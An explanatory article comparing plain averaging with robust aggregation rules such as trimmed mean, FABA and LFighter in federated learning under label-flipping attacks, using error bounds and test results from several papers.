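With nine honest clients and ten classes, $\xi$ is at least 0.8 times the length of the longest average image. If the malicious client's images are about as bright as the others, $A$ and $\xi$ then differ by at most a constant factor. Intuitively, a client that relabels its 7s as 1s sends an update much like that of an honest client with only 1s, so the two updates are about equally far from the mean.

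The constant factor could still be large. With ten classes, the limit on $A$ is 6.3 times the length of an average image, so $A$ could be almost eight times $\xi$, making the squared error about 62 times as large as it would be if $A$ and $\xi$ were equal. The researchers' measurements were more favourable to plain averaging: with one class per client, $\xi$ was close to $A$ in softmax regression and two kinds of neural network.

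### The error bounds

The theorems cover training with momentum and one local step per round. They bound the average squared length of the honest clients' combined gradient, which is zero where their combined loss is flat. After long training, this average is at most $15\delta^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $15\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule.

The table gives the errors as multiples of $\xi^2$, assuming $A = \xi$. The first two numerical columns leave out all constants. The next two include the constants from the paper's appendix for ten clients, except the shared factor of 15.

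| Rule | Order of the error | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 10%, with constants | 30%, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 35 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 | 0.08 | 36 |
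| Lower bound for any method | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | – | – |

Ignoring constants, the errors of the trimmed mean and FABA are within a factor of about two of plain averaging's error when 10% of clients are malicious. At 30%, FABA's error is 100 times that of plain averaging, because the malicious share is close to one third, where FABA's guarantee fails.

The trimmed mean's constants include a factor that the paper's main comparison leaves out. In the appendix,

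$$\rho = \frac{3\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\min\big(\sqrt{D}, \sqrt{R}\big)$$

where $D$ is the number of parameters. The rule treats each parameter separately, and a different honest client may be the outlier at each one, so the errors can add up. For a model with many parameters, the bound on the squared error is nine times as large with nine honest clients and 90 times as large with 90. The paper's statement that the trimmed mean matches the lower bound when $\delta$ is small therefore holds only if the number of honest clients doesn't grow.

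These are upper bounds, and some are too loose to predict how a rule performs. A server that used the gradient of any single honest client would have a squared error of at most $\xi^2$, or 1 in the table's units, so a value of 35 probably reflects a loose proof more than the rule's actual error.

The lower bound applies to any method that doesn't know which clients are honest. Suppose nine of ten clients send one gradient and the tenth sends another. The tenth may be malicious, or it may be an honest client with rare data while one of the nine is malicious. The server receives the same ten gradients in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The proof gives an error of at least $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)/8$. Plain averaging matches this order when $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, but the constants in the two bounds, 15 and 1/8, differ by a factor of 120.

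The guarantee for plain averaging holds for any malicious fraction below 100%, but averaging is still unsafe when most clients are malicious. If 90% of clients flip their labels, the average can be as far as $0.9A$ from the honest gradient, which is far enough for the model to learn the false labels.

### One parameter with uneven data

Suppose ten clients report a gradient for the bias of the dog neuron. Three honest clients have dog images and report −0.3, six honest clients have none and report +0.05, and one client that relabels its dog images reports +0.7.

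| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the nine honest clients | −0.067 | 0 |
| Plain averaging | +0.010 | 0.077 |
| Median | +0.050 | 0.117 |
| Trimmed mean, one at each end | −0.038 | 0.029 |
| FABA | −0.067 | 0 |

The median does worse than plain averaging because most clients have no dogs in their data. The trimmed mean does better, although it drops one of the three honest clients with dogs as well as the label-flipping client, while FABA removes only the label-flipping client.

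The result changes at a neuron that the attack doesn't affect. Suppose each client holds one class, and the only client with horses reports −0.3 for the horse neuron. The other nine, including the flipper, report +0.05. The honest mean is +0.011, and plain averaging gives +0.015. The median, the trimmed mean and FABA all give +0.05, because they ignore the only client with horses. In a ten-class task, relabelling one class as another mainly affects two output neurons, so the other eight resemble the horse neuron in this example. Examples alone can't show whether a robust rule gains more at the two affected neurons than it loses at the other eight, because that depends on the actual values.

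### Tests with ten clients

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One of the ten clients was malicious and flipped all its labels using either the fixed or the dynamic rule. They split the data evenly, mildly unevenly (Dirichlet parameter 1), or with one class per client.

In softmax regression on even data, every method came close to the accuracy without an attack, but plain averaging was visibly the worst. On mildly uneven data, FABA and LFighter did best, although plain averaging matched them on CIFAR-10. With one class per client, plain averaging was the most accurate method for all three models under both flipping rules, while the trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. Plain averaging generally remained the most accurate in that setting when two or three of the ten clients were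 malicious, although every method became less accurate.

The split with one class per client is an odd test of label flipping. The malicious client holds every example of its class, so no client has correct labels for that class. Even if the server excluded the attacker, the model couldn't learn the class, and its accuracy would be at most about 90%. The test therefore mostly measures how well each rule preserves accuracy on the other nine classes.

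The earlier results for plain averaging on digits, at six levels of unevenness, come from the two-layer network. The researchers tested four other methods on the same data. Each cell shows the accuracy without an attack, then the accuracy when the malicious client flipped all its labels by the fixed rule.

| Dirichlet parameter | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
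|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% → 94.2% | 93.9% → 93.8% | 94.1% → 94.2% | 94.2% → 94.4% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| 1 | 94.4% → 94.2% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 93.9% → 94.1% | 93.6% → 94.3% | 94.0% → 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% → 83.3% | 92.5% → 83.1% | 94.0% → 94.3% | 91.7% → 94.5% | 91.3% → 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% → 85.7% | 93.2% → 89.5% | 89.8% → 93.8% | 86.2% → 93.7% | 87.6% → 81.1% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% → 83.1% | 93.0% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 74.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 85.2% → 75.1% |
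| 0.01 | 94.6% → 85.1% | 91.6% → 82.8% | 86.8% → 77.3% | 86.8% → 81.6% | 80.1% → 72.6% |

When the attacker flipped all its labels, plain averaging was the most accurate method only on the most uneven data. At a parameter of 0.1, which is already very uneven, LFighter beat it by 11 points. Plain averaging did better against weaker attacks, coming first at 0.03 with up to 80% of the attacker's labels flipped, at 0.05 with up to 60% and at 0.1 with up to 40%. It was the most accurate method in 15 of the 30 combinations of unevenness and attack strength.

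Without an attack, plain averaging was the most accurate method at every level of unevenness. At 0.01, the other methods were between 3 and 14 points behind. Much of plain averaging's advantage on very uneven data therefore arises because the robust rules lose accuracy even when every client is honest, as in the horse example.

LFighter and FABA were sometimes more accurate with an attacker than without one. At 0.03, LFighter's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 94.0%. Both methods discard clients in every round, so without an attack they can only discard honest ones. A client that flips all its labels probably stands out enough for them to discard it instead. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

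The paper recommends plain averaging when data is sufficiently uneven or when the attack disturbs gradients about as much as honest clients' gradients differ. This advice would be hard to apply because the server can't measure $\xi$ or $A$ without knowing which clients are honest. The comparison also leaves out bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, which are designed to make robust rules work on uneven data.

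### Networks without a server

In 2026, the same four researchers extended the analysis to networks in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* shows that on very uneven data, weighted averaging has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for any connected network. The best robust rule of the kind studied has an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest malicious share in any group made up of an honest client and its neighbours.

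In one test network of ten clients, the overall malicious share was 1/10 and the largest local share was 1/9, which makes the robust rule's squared error about 23% larger than plain averaging's, ignoring constants. In ordinary federated learning, which has a central server, the two shares are equal, so in theory plain averaging and the best robust rule have the same order of error. Any advantage for plain averaging has to come from constants and from factors such as $1/(1-2\delta)^2$.

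The structure of the network can matter more than these factors. In a second test, the clients formed a line, with the attacker between two groups of honest clients. In a third, the attacker had a link to every honest client, and some honest clients had only one honest neighbour. Weighted averaging was the most accurate method on the most uneven data in both networks, including for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. In the line, a rule that ignores the attacker also cuts the only connection between the two honest groups. Averaging keeps them connected, because the attacker follows the training procedure and so passes on part of what it receives.

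Robust rules did better than averaging on even data in the third network. FABA and a related rule called IOS were the most accurate on mildly uneven data in the first network.

### The case for robust rules

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether a defence against clients that can send anything is excessive when attackers can only poison their data. They conclude that it isn't. They measure unevenness by $\zeta^2$, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. If $f$ of $n$ clients have poisoned data, no method in the broad class they study can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than the order of

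$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ describes how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order even if the malicious clients send arbitrary updates. By this measure, preparing for the stronger attacker costs nothing.

This error grows in proportion to the malicious fraction, while the error in Peng and colleagues' bound grows with its square. The difference comes mostly from how each paper measures unevenness. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' worst case, a few honest clients are far from the rest, so the largest distance $\xi$ is well above $\zeta$. With ten clients and one attacker, $\xi$ is about $2.7\zeta$, so $\delta^2\xi^2$ is about $0.07\zeta^2$, close to the $0.1\zeta^2$ from the linear formula.

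The papers differ on what the attacker can change. Farhadkhani and colleagues let it change the inputs as well as the labels. In softmax regression, longer inputs produce longer gradients, so an attacker that can submit inputs of any size can make $A$ as large as it likes, and plain averaging loses its guarantee. If the software accepted only pixels within the normal range, the limit would still hold.

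The upper and lower bounds for the trimmed mean also differ by a factor of roughly 150 with ten clients and one attacker (about $3.8\zeta^2/\mu$ and $0.025\zeta^2/\mu$). Both papers call their preferred rule optimal, but the gaps are too wide for either theory to predict which rule would produce the better model in a particular system. Farhadkhani and colleagues also leave out attacks on a chosen class. Peng and colleagues don't report recall for each class, so we can't tell from their tests which rule best protects a single class.

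Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider false data spread across all clients, as ordinary labelling mistakes might be. If $b$ of each client's $m$ examples are false, the extra error is of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary between examples within a client. This error doesn't depend on how much clients differ from one another. When they differ a lot, poisoning all the data of one client in ten does more harm than poisoning a tenth of every client's data. To reach the best possible order, each client first takes a trimmed mean of its own examples' gradients, and the server then takes a trimmed mean of the clients' results.

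### Performance on new data

These bounds concern how well training minimises the loss. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, examine how well the trained model handles new data, and they do find a difference between the two kinds of attacker. They measure how much the model's loss can change when one honest training example is replaced. The less it changes, the closer the model's performance on new data should be to its performance in training.

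Their main results are for a rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree most closely. Poisoned data adds instability of the order $f/(n-f)$. Clients that can send arbitrary updates add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up a third or more of the total. With five malicious clients out of 15, these formulas give 0.5 for poisoned data and 1 for arbitrary updates. With seven, they give about 0.9 and 2.6. In simulations with one to seven malicious clients out of 15, arbitrary updates also did more harm than the worst poisoned data when fewer than a third of the clients were malicious. The researchers have not proved that a gap exists in that range.

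They also prove that SMEA is less stable than plain averaging under data poisoning. A simplified version of their construction has three clients with gradients of 0, −1 and +0.99, one of which may be malicious. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and +0.99, and gets +0.495. If the first client has 100 examples, changing one can move its gradient from 0 to −0.01. The closest pair is then −0.01 and −1, and the result jumps to −0.505. The plain average barely moves, from −0.003 to −0.007.

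Boudou and colleagues nevertheless dismiss plain averaging because it is not guaranteed to reach a low loss when some clients misbehave. That is true if clients can send any update they like, but if they can only poison their data, the paper's own assumptions limit the length of every gradient. By Peng and colleagues' argument, the error of plain averaging would then be limited as well.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the attacker

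A server's operator can't know in advance whether a malicious client will only flip labels. Blanchard and colleagues showed that if clients can write their own updates, a single malicious one can make the plain average equal any vector it chooses. Using a robust rule unnecessarily usually does less harm. In the digit tests without an attack, FABA was less than half a point behind plain averaging at Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 5, and about eight points behind at 0.01. An operator who expects only moderately uneven data therefore has little reason to give up a robust rule.

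Norm bounding might be a reasonable compromise for very uneven data. It keeps every client in the average, including the only one with horses, and limits the influence of even a model poisoner. If update length is capped at $M$, a malicious fraction $\delta$ of clients can move the average of the capped updates by at most $2\delta M$. Neither of Peng and colleagues' papers tests norm bounding.

Boudou and colleagues suggest restricting the attacker with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each client would commit to a dataset before training, then prove that its inputs are within an allowed range and that its updates come from that dataset. This would stop clients from making up their own updates, as plain averaging requires. A client with false labels would still pass the check, so the researchers recommend combining the proofs with a robust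 training method.
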